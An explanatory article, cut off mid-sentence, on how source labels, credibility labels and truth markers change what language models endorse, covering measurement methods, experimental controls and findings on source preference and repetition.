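# How source labels and truth markers change what language models endorse

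## What is a label, and what counts as endorsement?

A large language model is a program trained to predict text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Most of the claims a model handles in use come from web pages, company files or the user. These claims usually come with added information, such as the name of a newspaper in a search result or a user's remark that she heard something at work. Researchers have begun to measure how much this information changes a model's answers when the claim itself stays the same.

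To distinguish the cases, suppose a model reads one of six sentences about a bridge in an invented town called Orvale.

| Version | Text in the prompt | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | The Orvale Bridge opened in 1931. | None |
| Government office | According to the Orvale Department of Works, the Orvale Bridge opened in 1931. | Source label |
| Social media user | According to @quietmarlin4417, the Orvale Bridge opened in 1931. | Source label |
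| Track record | A source that is right 90% of the time reports that the Orvale Bridge opened in 1931. | Credibility label |
| Asserted as true | It is true that the Orvale Bridge opened in 1931. | Truth marker |
| Hearsay | Someone said that the Orvale Bridge opened in 1931. | Truth marker |

The *claim* is the content being judged, and it is the same in all six. A *label* is any text attached to the claim that gives its origin, reliability or truth. The bare sentence has no label, and experimenters compare the others with it as the *blind condition*.

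A *source label* names who or what a claim comes from. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used invented newspapers, government agencies, people and social media handles, so that the reputation of a real newspaper could not affect the result. A *credibility label* states how reliable the source is, usually by giving its record of past accuracy. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), the label states how often the source's earlier reports matched later verification. A *truth marker* presents the claim as true, presents it as false or leaves open whether it is true.

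The borders between categories are a little arbitrary. "Someone said that" mentions an unnamed source, but its main effect is to withdraw the writer's own commitment. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, divide the categories differently. Their typology of 19 ways to express a belief groups hearsay with appeals to authority and reports such as "My brother believes", because all of these give the basis for a claim. Words like "definitely" and "might" go under certainty, and the remaining types vary the sentence's form or tone.

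### How a model turns text into probabilities

A model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything in the text so far, it computes a score called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state their confidence, applies the formula to a short list of candidate tokens, where f_i is the logit of candidate i:

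p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Suppose the prompt ends with a multiple-choice question where A is 1931 and B is 1934, and the model gives A a logit of 2 and B a logit of 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, A gets a probability of 7.39/10.11, or 0.73, and B gets 0.27.

Those scores depend on both the model's training and the prompt. What the model learned in training is stored in its parameters, the numbers that stay fixed while it answers. The prompt affects the scores only while its text remains in the model's context. A prompt can contradict what the model learned, as in "The capital of France is London. What's the capital of France?"

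Experimenters can test labels on claims that contradict a model's stored knowledge or on claims about things absent from its training. Du and colleagues kept only facts that a model had already answered correctly, then contradicted them. Schuster and colleagues wrote about fictional people, buildings and events. The same label can appear to have a weak effect in the first design and a strong one in the second.

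### Four measures of endorsement

*Endorsement* is how far a model sides with a claim. Experimenters measure it in four main ways.

The **probability of an answer token** comes straight from the softmax. Schuster and colleagues show a model two conflicting tables, ask for A or B, and rescale the two probabilities so that they sum to one. Their measure of a label's effect is then a subtraction:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

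They present every pair in both orders, since models also favour options because of their position. This measure detects shifts too small to change the model's answer.

A **stated probability** is a number or phrase that the model writes out. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) has models end their replies with a percentage, in separate conversations with and without the new information. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Anyone can collect such answers, even from a commercial model whose internal probabilities are unavailable. However, the numbers cluster at the ends of the scale. Jhang points out that if a model already reports 100%, a supporting sentence cannot raise it.

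An **agreement rating** places the claim on a scale, say from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 7 for "strongly agree". Ratings suit opinions, which may have no correct answer and so no probability of being correct. However, a rating of 6 does not correspond to a fixed probability.

Some studies measure endorsement through a **choice between answers**. Zhang and colleagues give a model two conflicting reports, swap the track records of the two sources, and count how often the model chooses the report from the source with the better record. Du and colleagues ask two yes-or-no questions about each claim. They count a model as accepting that London is the capital of France only if it answers yes for London and no for Paris, because some models favour "no" whatever the question. This kind of measure detects a shift in the model's preference only if the shift is large enough to change its answer.

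These measures can disagree about a single claim. For example, the government label might raise the token probability of 1931 from 0.55 to 0.70 and the model's rating from 5 to 6, while its stated confidence stays at 90% and it picks 1931 with or without the label. An experimenter measuring token probability would correctly report an effect of 15 percentage points, and one measuring stated confidence or the model's choice would correctly report no effect.

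Two measures of what a model endorses can disagree widely. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) told models that a source had reported some probability of heads for a coin. They then compared the probability each model gave to heads on the next toss with its explicit estimate of the number of heads in a hundred tosses. For each measure, they calculated a slope, which is 1 if the answer changes one-for-one with the reported probability and 0 if it doesn't change with it at all. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the next-toss probability had a slope of 0.01. The explicit estimates of that model and two others of similar size had slopes of 0.5 to 1.0. An experimenter who looked only at Llama's next-toss probabilities would conclude that it had ignored the report.

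Token probability also depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answer fixed and changed only that text. The answer's mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 in the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated (closer to the model's actual accuracy). Stated confidence tends to be high, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found it 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same items. The two measures may also come from different mechanisms. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the internal state that produces the first token of the answer had no causal effect on the confidence the model later stated. That confidence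 appeared to come from a separate assessment, made after the answer, of how well the answer fitted the question.

Asking a model how credible a source is differs from measuring how the source affects its answers. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, across 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 38 of them, the model's reply significantly favoured one source, while its answers about claims had significantly favoured the other.

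A label's effect is always measured in a particular way, so a null result on one measure does not refute a positive result on another.

### Priors and log-odds

A model's *prior* is the probability it gives an answer before it sees the labelled claim. The same label effect can change that probability by different amounts depending on the prior. The *odds* of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, p/(1 − p), and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 0.50 has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while a probability of 0.20 has odds of 1 to 4 and log-odds of −1.39.

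Suppose a label multiplies the odds by four, which adds 1.39 to the log-odds.

| Prior | Prior log-odds | Probability after the label | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.50 | +30 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | +30 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.97 | +7 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.997 | less than +1 |

The label shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every row, although its effect looks weaker in percentage points as the model becomes surer. Log-odds also relate directly to a model's computation, because the log-odds between two answer tokens equal the difference between their logits, which was 2 − 1 = 1 in the earlier example. However, a stated probability of 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, and models often state such figures.

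Two priors can also have the same value but differ in how firmly they are held. Li and colleagues use the textbook case of an observer who starts with no view about a coin and, after k heads in n tosses, predicts heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). An observer who has seen one head in two tosses predicts heads with probability 0.5, and so does one who has seen twenty heads in forty. After one more head, the first observer moves to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51. Two models that both assign 1931 a probability of 0.5 may therefore respond quite differently to the same government label.

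### Why an effect need not be a bias

A town's works department is more likely than a stranger on social media to have a record of when the town's bridge opened, so a reader who gave their reports equal weight would be ignoring useful information. Zhang and colleagues support weighing sources differently by citing two lines of research in cognitive science. Work on *epistemic vigilance* holds that people actively assess whether a message and its source deserve trust, and studies of advice-taking find that people rely more on advisers with better records. On this view, a source's history is evidence about its latest claim, but the order in which two reports appear in a prompt usually is not.

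Truth markers are harder to judge. A writer who states that a bridge opened in 1931 has already vouched for the date, so "it is true that" should add very little. A writer who adds "someone said that" no longer vouches for it, so somewhat less endorsement seems reasonable.

Calling an effect a *bias* requires some account of how large it should have been. In simple cases, Bayes' rule provides one. If two answers start out equally likely and a source that is right 90% of the time picks one, the reader should be 90% confident in that answer. Many experiments have no such standard. Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for disputes that the evidence leaves open, and Jhang makes no claim about how far a model should have moved.

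Psychologists have studied the same question in people since the middle of the last century. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. Straight after reading, the net share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones, although students learned the facts equally well from both. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a later meta-analysis that also found a moderate immediate effect on attitudes, of 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations. In Hovland and Weiss's study, the gap had closed after four weeks. Agreement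 with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving both at roughly 12 to 14% by the paper's figures. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with its source. The delayed rise in agreement with distrusted sources is called the *sleeper effect*. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, described it as "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". Kumkale and Albarracín, in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available studies and found the rise where both the arguments and the reason for distrust had made a strong impression at first.

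### Accepting, repeating, complying and believing

A student can learn what an article says without being persuaded by it. Hovland and Weiss expressed that student's position as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". Interpreting a model's output takes at least as much care, because a model can answer "1931" for four different reasons.

The model may be *repeating* the claim. If asked what the works department reported, it can answer 1931 without endorsing the claim. Models show some grasp of the difference between repeating and asserting when they judge other speakers. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which sound absurd as assertions because asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. When the speaker was only reading the first half off a worksheet, the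 models judged the sentence sensible more often, by 40 percentage points on average and by 53 when they reasoned first. The same change in context added only 15 and 6 points, respectively, for an ordinary sentence. The models' written reasoning suggests that they were applying a remembered rule about such sentences rather than working out what the speaker believed.

A model that answers as if a claim were true may only be complying with an instruction. "For this exercise, assume the bridge opened in 1931" calls for answers that fit 1931, and a model can give them regardless of what it would otherwise say. This makes some measurements hard to interpret. In Du and colleagues' test, sentences beginning "Suppose" were among the forms after which models most often went along with a false claim, but going along is the appropriate response to a supposition. Contrary evidence can help distinguish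 compliance from endorsement. Li and colleagues compare a rate reported by a source, which new coin tosses ought eventually to overrule, with an instruction to treat the rate as exact regardless of any observations, which no number of tosses should override. The distinction is less clear in practice. Under one phrasing of the question, no new evidence moved a model off a reported rate, as if it had been instructed to treat the rate as exact. Under another phrasing with the same correct answer, the model gave the report as much weight as 54 tosses.

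*Accepting* a claim means using it to answer a question about the world. For example, the model accepts the claim that the bridge opened in 1931 if it gives that date when asked, without being told to pretend the claim is true. The four measures come closest to capturing acceptance, provided the question does not invite the model to repeat the claim or comply with an instruction.

*Believing* a claim requires more than giving a single answer in one conversation. A model that believed the bridge opened in 1931 would doubt a photograph, supposedly from 1928, of cars crossing it. It would also stand by the date if a user disagreed without giving a reason.

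## How do experiments separate a claim from its label?

A model that accepts a government office's date for a bridge may be responding to the office's name, or it might have preferred that date without any label, favoured it because it came first, or reacted to the extra text in the prompt. To isolate the label's effect, experimenters ask about the same claim with and without the label and keep the rest of the prompt as constant as they can.

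### The basic estimate

For each claim, the experimenter subtracts endorsement without the label from endorsement with it. The label's effect is the average of these differences over all N claims:

label effect = (1/N) Σ [E(claim i with label) − E(claim i without label)]

E can be any measure of endorsement. Schuster and colleagues' source preference metric has this form, with token probability as E. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to four claims about Orvale, first with no source and then credited to a government office.

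| Claim | Bare | With label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931 | 0.55 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| The library has twelve rooms | 0.48 | 0.57 | +0.09 |
| The mayor trained as a dentist | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| The spring fair lasts four days | 0.40 | 0.54 | +0.14 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.60 | +0.09 |

Comparing each claim with and without its label gives an estimated effect of 9 percentage points. If the experimenter had labelled only the claims about the bridge and the mayor, those two would have averaged 0.65 and the two unlabelled claims 0.44. The apparent effect would have been 21 points, mostly because the model rated the bridge and mayor claims as more plausible even without labels.

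Four claims are too few for a firm estimate. The differences vary so much that a standard 95% interval for the average runs from about −3 to +21 points. With 400 claims and the same spread, it would run from about 8 to 10 points. Researchers often calculate such intervals with a *bootstrap*, in which they draw a new sample from the original claims thousands of times, allowing repeats, and recompute the average each time.

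### Separating the label from the content

The blind condition shows whether a label raises or lowers a score. Suppose a model scores an essay 7 out of 10 when told that it wrote the essay itself and 5 when told that another model did. The 2-point gap could mean that the first label raises the score, that the second lowers it, or both. If the blind score is 7, the second label lowers the score by 2 points and the first has no effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) uses each model's blind scores as a baseline for this reason.

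The blind condition, which names no source, still has to include the claim. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested models on questions they answered correctly on their own, then added a message with a wrong answer. The experimenters credited the message to a teammate or an unverified tool, or gave no source. The table gives the share of answers that changed from right to wrong.

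| Message in the prompt | gpt-4o-mini | deepseek-v3.2 | kimi-k2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Wrong answer, no source | 28.1% | 15.6% | 8.6% |
| Wrong answer from a teammate | 26.6% | 15.6% | 4.3% |
| Wrong answer from an unverified tool | 25.0% | 12.5% | 4.3% |

The second row shows that the wrong answer hurt gpt-4o-mini's performance just as much without a source as with one. An experimenter who compared only the first and third rows would have attributed the 25-point effect to deference to teammates.

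Each row covers only 64 to 70 questions, so one answer changes the score by about 1.5 points and the test could easily miss a small label effect. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) used larger samples to look for one. It compared two prompts containing the same two-sentence argument, which differed only in whether a sentence described the source as anonymous or as an expert. In four newer models, the expert label had an effect of 1.2 to 2.4 points. No single model's effect was statistically significant, but the pooled effect was 2.0 points (95% interval 0.7 to 3.3).

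The same paper checks whether the label matters more when the source disagrees with the model. If a label only adds deference, it should make a model abandon its answer more often when the source disagrees and less often, by the same amount, when the source agrees. Only GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B showed an additional effect specific to disagreement.

Writing a prompt with no label at all is hard. In the experiment with wrong answers, the version without a source still introduced the message as "Candidate analysis". Schuster and colleagues compared a table that named its source with one marked "No source available", which a reader could take as a warning. When they repeated the comparison without that phrase, almost all models still preferred information from institutions, but less strongly, and naming an individual as the source had mixed effects. They consider this version less reliable,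 because a table with no source line might have a source that the prompt leaves out. Still, the phrase probably caused part of the original effect.

### Swapping labels and inventing sources

If a model prefers one newspaper's articles, it may be responding to their quality or to the newspaper's name. An experimenter can test which by swapping the labels on two articles without changing their text.

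*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) applies this method to items that AI agents found in response to search requests. The two items in each pair answer the same request and satisfy exactly the same requirements, according to an assessment that ignored the source. The experimenters replaced any mention of the source in the title or text with "the website". They then showed each item with each source name in each position, which took four prompts per pair.

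Experiments can also swap credibility labels. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) gives a model a claim to check and several pieces of evidence, each with a web domain and a trust rating. Its test swaps the HIGH and LOW ratings but leaves the domains and texts unchanged. If a set contains sources rated HIGH and none rated LOW, the swap should lower trust. In a mixed set, the swap reverses which sources the ratings mark as more trustworthy, so no single direction of change is expected.

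Swapping the sources of two claims measures a different quantity from the basic estimate, which compares labelled claims with a blind condition. Suppose a model gives 1931 a probability of 0.55 in the blind condition, where neither 1931 nor 1934 has a source. The probability rises to 0.70 when 1931 is attributed to the government and 1934 to a stranger, and falls to 0.42 when the sources are exchanged. The basic estimate is 15 percentage points, while the swap gives 28 because it adds the 15 points that 1931 gains in one version to the 13 it loses in the other.

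Using invented subjects and newspapers keeps a model's knowledge of real ones from affecting the result. Schuster and colleagues started with 373 fictional entities and changed one detail at a time, for example by moving a date or altering a number by up to 20%, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting records. They made newspaper names by putting fictional towns into common patterns such as "The … Herald", and excluded invented people whose names had English Wikipedia pages.

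A model might not recognise a made-up newspaper as a newspaper, so the researchers asked 13 models to classify the sources. Every model was right at least 98% of the time. The researchers also checked that the altered details were as plausible as the originals. When no sources were given, models chose the altered version between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, close to an even split.

Writing style can also signal credibility, because official notices and social media posts rarely sound alike. Schuster and colleagues put every record in the same table format, so two conflicting records differed only in the disputed value and the source line.

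### Order, length and wording

A preference for whichever answer comes first can look like a label effect. Suppose that, without labels, a model gives 1931 a probability of 0.60 when that date comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. Adding a government label to the date raises these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.55. The label adds 15 percentage points in either order, but comparing the labelled date when it comes first with the unlabelled date when it comes second would give a 35-point effect. Presenting every pair in both orders, with and without the label, removes this error from the average.

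Error from the order of the reports can be much larger than the effect under study. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the order of two reports, the choices of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, shifted by 43.7 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points when they swapped the sources' track records.

Averaging over both orders does not fully recover a label's effect when a model has a strong position bias. If a model gives the first answer a probability of 0.99 regardless of its content, a label has almost no room to show an effect in either order. Schuster and colleagues found that models with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences, with a correlation of −0.4. They conclude that their estimates are, if anything, too low.

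A label also makes the prompt longer, and extra text can change an answer regardless of its content. Experimenters test for this with a *sham*, irrelevant material of about the same length. Zhang and colleagues added an organised record of evidence that was already in the prompt. In Qwen3.5-27B, the record reduced the effect of report order from 41.8 points to about 2. Sham text alone reduced it to 16.0 points, so the record's content accounts for only about 14 of the 40 points. In Qwen3.6-27B, the sham reduced the order effect from 26.7 to 11.7 points. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, became more sensitive to order with either text.

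Schuster and colleagues found that models favoured newspapers with large circulations, but any large number might have had this effect, regardless of its meaning. As a sham control, they labelled the same kind of number "Article ID" instead, and the preference disappeared.

An apparent label effect may also come from the wording of the instructions. Schuster and colleagues tried three variations on their main prompt and checked whether each of 13 models still ranked four types of source in the same order. The order stayed the same in 12 models when they called the answers 1 and 2 instead of A and B, in 10 when they rephrased the instruction, and in only 8 when they drew less attention to the sources. The overall ranking across models was the same every time. A general pattern across many models may therefore hold even when the result for one of them depends on the prompt.

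### Abstaining and starting afresh

If two records about a fictional person disagree and neither has a source, the best answer is that the question can't yet be answered. A prompt that allows only A or B rules out that response and makes a slight leaning look like a real preference. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" and presented the tables and answers in all six possible orders. Without sources, the average probability of abstaining ranged from 0.2% to 59.4% across models and was below 10% in 8 of 13, so most models usually chose a date or a profession without a basis for choosing. The source preferences persisted with the extra option, and 11 models ranked the source types in the same order as before.

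Taking both measurements in one conversation can also distort the results. The model reads its answer to the bare question before judging the labelled claim, and it may just repeat that answer. An early question about the sources could draw attention to a label that the model would otherwise have ignored. Zhang and colleagues send 48 separate requests for each scenario, so the model never sees its answer about which source has the better record when it chooses between the sources' reports.

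When models generate answers with some randomness, comparing separate conversations adds noise. Jhang asked models the same question twice, in fresh conversations, for a subset of 20 items. The two stated probabilities differed by an average of 9.6 points in Qwen3-8B, 7.7 in OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 in gpt-6.1-sol. An 8-point change on one claim could therefore be noise in either of the smaller models, although an average over hundreds of claims can still be precise. Experimenters can remove this noise by reading token probabilities or by always taking the most probable token. The fact-checking test that swaps trust ratings always takes the most probable token, so any change in its results must come from the ratings.

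### How the form of the question changes the result

Even with all of these controls, the size of an effect can depend on how the experimenter asks for a probability. *Hearsay or Fact?* measured this dependence in 15 configurations, each a model run in a particular way. Each item began with an image caption and a statement about the scene. People had written one sentence that made the statement more likely and another that made it less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest it has rained, but a water festival nearby weakens that conclusion.

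Jhang asked for the probability of each statement before and after the new sentence, using two formats. One asked for a single estimate. The other asked for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely the model considered that estimate, and he took their weighted average. He then calculated how far the answers moved in the expected direction. If p₀ is the prior, p₊ the probability after the supporting sentence and p₋ the probability after the opposing one, this movement is:

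s = ½[(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)] = ½(p₊ − p₋)

The table shows five of the configurations. "Extreme answers" are those of at most 5% or at least 95%.

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
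| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 38.8% | 22.5% | 26.6 points | 24.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 points | 22.5 points |

Asking for five estimates reduced the share of extreme answers in every configuration, by 0.065 to 0.391. The change in measured movement ranged from −13.7 to +0.5 points, and the small increase, in Claude Sonnet 5.5, was indistinguishable from zero. For OLMo, the movement measured with five estimates was less than a third of that measured with a single estimate on the same sentences.

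Averaging explains part of the loss, since the mean of scattered estimates tends to lie nearer the middle of the scale. It cannot explain all of the loss in OLMo, where even the highest-weighted estimate moved by only about 5.5 points. When asked for a single estimate, OLMo gave the same number before and after 29% of the new sentences. When asked for five, it almost always gave a different number, but the share of answers that moved in the wrong direction rose from about 16% to about 40%.

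Asking for weights may hinder some models. In a smaller exploratory test on gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1-mini, Jhang asked only for the five estimates, without weights. Most of the lost movement returned, but the estimates were also much closer together. The dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the answer, so the experiment cannot establish which format gives better probabilities.

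When endorsement of a claim is already at 100%, a supporting label can't raise it, but a discrediting label can still lower it. Suppose a supporting label adds 15 points to any claim that starts at 85% or below. If six claims out of ten start at 60% and four at 100%, the average rise is 9 points. A discrediting label that takes 15 points off every claim would produce an average drop of 15, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that models respond more strongly to doubt than to support.

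Jhang's movement measure also has this problem, even though the prior cancels out of the formula. If a model states 100% before the new sentence, 100% after the supporting one and 60% after the opposing one, its movement is 20 points, all from the opposing sentence. Five estimates can lower the prior and leave room for an increase, but they may also weaken the model's response. Another solution is to choose claims that start near 50%, as Schuster and colleagues did with their invented records.

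### What the controls cannot settle

Tighter experimental control makes the material less like what a model normally reads. Real sources have reputations that depend on the subject. Schuster and colleagues point out that Hovland and Weiss's students trusted Oppenheimer over *Pravda* on atomic submarines, although a newspaper is usually trusted more than an individual. The conflicts in Schuster and colleagues' own experiments are also between equally plausible answers, whereas a real search might return a mainstream account of the moon landing beside a conspiracy theory.

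Some evidence suggests that the test material affects the results. Zhang and colleagues wrote most of their scenarios to be as closely matched as possible and 80 others in more natural prose. Swapping the sources' track records changed GPT-5.4's choices by 6.3 points in the matched scenarios and by 16.2 in the natural ones. The researchers invented both sets, so neither figure measures the effect on real documents. Swapping source names on items from real searches comes closer to measuring it, but can attribute a text to a source that would never publish it.

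A forced choice may also be a poor predictor of free answers. Schuster and colleagues required the models to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, and they acknowledge that other evaluation methods could give different results. In a free answer about the bridge, a model could give both dates with their sources or choose one and explain why, and the probability of the letter A does not show which it would do.

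## Which kinds of source do models favour when facts conflict?

When a civil registry and a social media user give different birth dates for the same person, most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested lean towards the registry. The 13 models are open-weight (anyone can download their parameters) and come from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families. They have 3 to 72 billion parameters and date from 2024 and 2025, so they are well behind today's strongest systems.

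The 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts and their sources are invented. The sources are government agencies, newspapers, individuals and social media users. Each agency fits the subject of the fact it reports, so a civil registry reports on people. The individuals have common American names such as Jared Baker.

### The calculation for one pair

In one of the prompts, two tables describe a small business owner called Sarah Kim. They agree on her height, her eye colour and everything else except her date of birth, which is 15 October 1986 in one table and 14 August 1987 in the other. Suppose the first table names the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights as its source and the second names a social media user. The source preference is then:

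SP = P(1986 | registry and user named) − P(1986 | no sources named)

The table below uses made-up probabilities for this pair in both orders. The last column gives the probability of 1986, rescaled so that the probabilities of the two dates sum to one.

| Position of the registry's table | Sources named? | Raw probability of 1986 | Raw probability of 1987 | Rescaled probability of 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
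| First | No | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.667 |
| First | Yes | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.800 |
| Second | No | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.333 |
| Second | Yes | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.500 |

Naming the sources adds 13.3 percentage points to 1986 when the registry's table comes first and 16.7 when it comes second. The source preference for this pair is the average of the two, 15 points. The model's preference for government over social media is the average source preference across all the pairs, with new sources drawn for each pair.

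This net figure could come from the registry's name, the user's handle or both. Comparing each kind of source with a table marked "No source available" helps to show which.

### Institutions ahead of individuals

All 13 models favoured a table with any kind of source, even a random handle, over one marked "No source available". The preference for government over social media therefore seems to come from a larger boost for government sources rather than a penalty for social media users. However, the boost for individuals was inconsistent once the researchers removed the phrase "No source available".

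When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 models favoured institutions (government and newspapers) over individuals and social media users. No model's preferences were circular, as they would be if it favoured government over newspapers, newspapers over individuals and individuals over government. To get an overall order, Schuster and colleagues treated each model's ranking as a ballot in a ranked-choice election. Government came first and newspapers second, followed by individuals and social media users. Agreement between the models' rankings was 0.74 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

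A model can rank sources consistently even when its preferences between them are small. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, favoured a government source over an unattributed table by 29.6 points, but over a social media user by only 3.4 points.

When sources of the same kind conflicted, models tended to favour newspapers with circulations of 25,000 or more over those with 5,000 or fewer, and accounts with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. All 13 models showed this pattern, although popularity is at best an indirect sign of accuracy.

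Personal details mattered much less. Most models slightly favoured people with academic titles over those without, older people over younger ones, and women over men, although people in the human studies that the researchers cite found men more credible. Most models also slightly favoured a newspaper from the same place as the subject of the record. Handles made from a first and last name, which people tend to trust more than random ones, had no consistent effect.

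### Repetition against source

Two social media users who agree might reasonably outweigh one government office if each checked the date separately, but a user who posts the same table twice adds no new evidence. To separate the effect of a majority from that of repeated text, Schuster and colleagues gave the user's side extra support in three ways, while the government's side kept a single table.

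| Support for the social media version | Average shift in source preference | Side that models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.90 points | Social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.17 points | Government |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.04 points | Social media |

In the first two prompts, two named users report the same date, but only the prompt that printed the table twice reversed the preference for government. Repeating one user's table had nearly as large an effect, so the second user's name accounts for little of the 33.90 points. In Gemma-3-4B, repetition moved the result by 33.2 points, about ten times the model's original preference for government over social media.

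Models also favoured a table marked "No source available" and shown twice over a sourced table shown once. The effect of repetition was larger when neither table had a source, which suggests that a source on the other side partly counteracted the repetition. Psychologists have found a similar *illusory truth effect* in people, who tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

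Repeated text is common in the material that models search. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. They regard this as a lower bound because their sample left out many of the matching articles. In a labelled sample of the matches, most of the real copies came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. Articles from several newspapers in a search result may therefore all be copies of one reporter's work.

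The same researchers tested how models judge such copies. They showed four models false claims about invented people, attributed to invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The models could not have known the claims were false, and they accepted true ones at nearly the same rates. The table shows, for three of the models, the share of 80 false claims each accepted.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
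|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 0% |

Llama 3.2 3B is also one of the 13 models in the experiment with tables, where repeating a single user's table was enough to make the model favour it. Here, three copies from a single outlet were not enough, and the model accepted the claim only when the copies came from different outlets. The form of the question may explain the difference. A small effect from repetition can change a model's choice between two dates, but it takes a larger effect to make a model accept a claim when it can answer "false". Metales and colleagues also ran a compressed version of the model, which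 could have contributed.

Adding copies sometimes lowered acceptance, which fell to 44% in Llama and 50% in phi4 with ten copies. Padding the prompt to a similar length with unrelated reports had no such effect on phi4, so length alone doesn't explain its drop.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of the four models to follow the note consistently, but it overcorrected. Three copies of one report provide only as much evidence as a single report, and the model accepted a single report 64% of the time. With the note, it accepted none of the false claims and none of the true claims about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim.

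Some newer models can weigh dependent reports almost perfectly when the prompt gives them the numbers. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports from two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly errors from the same source were correlated. At one level of correlation, three agreeing reports from one source should have counted as 1.274 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 counted them as 1.274, GPT-6.1 Sol as 1.275 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as 2.177. When the three reports were certain to agree, and so should have counted as one, Haiku counted them as 2.914.

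Opus and Sol reasoned before answering in this test, but Haiku had reasoning switched off, so the gap may reflect the reasoning as much as the model. Search results also rarely show how their sources depend on one another. The experiment therefore shows that models can avoid overcounting, but not how often these models overcount in ordinary use.

Results are also mixed when models rate truth. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) placed models in simulated social media feeds and compared their ratings of repeated and unseen statements. Gemma-3-4B rated repeated statements as truer, and Llama-3.1-8B rated them as slightly truer. GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth and was mildly sceptical of repeated content. The finding that every model favours repetition is therefore limited to tests that force a choice between two unfamiliar facts.

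### What prompting and finetuning repaired

Schuster and colleagues first tried to remove the repetition effect by instructing models to identify and assess the sources behind each answer. They added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The instruction weakened the effect in all four model families, but only the largest Llama model returned to its original ranking of sources. Asking models to assess the sources, without mentioning repetition, helped slightly less.

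They then finetuned Gemma-3-4B, which means that they trained it further on examples of the desired behaviour. A frozen copy of the original model supplied the targets. Each training example had two versions, one with two conflicting tables and one in which a table appeared twice. The new model had to match the frozen model's answer to the unrepeated version in both cases, and training minimised this loss:

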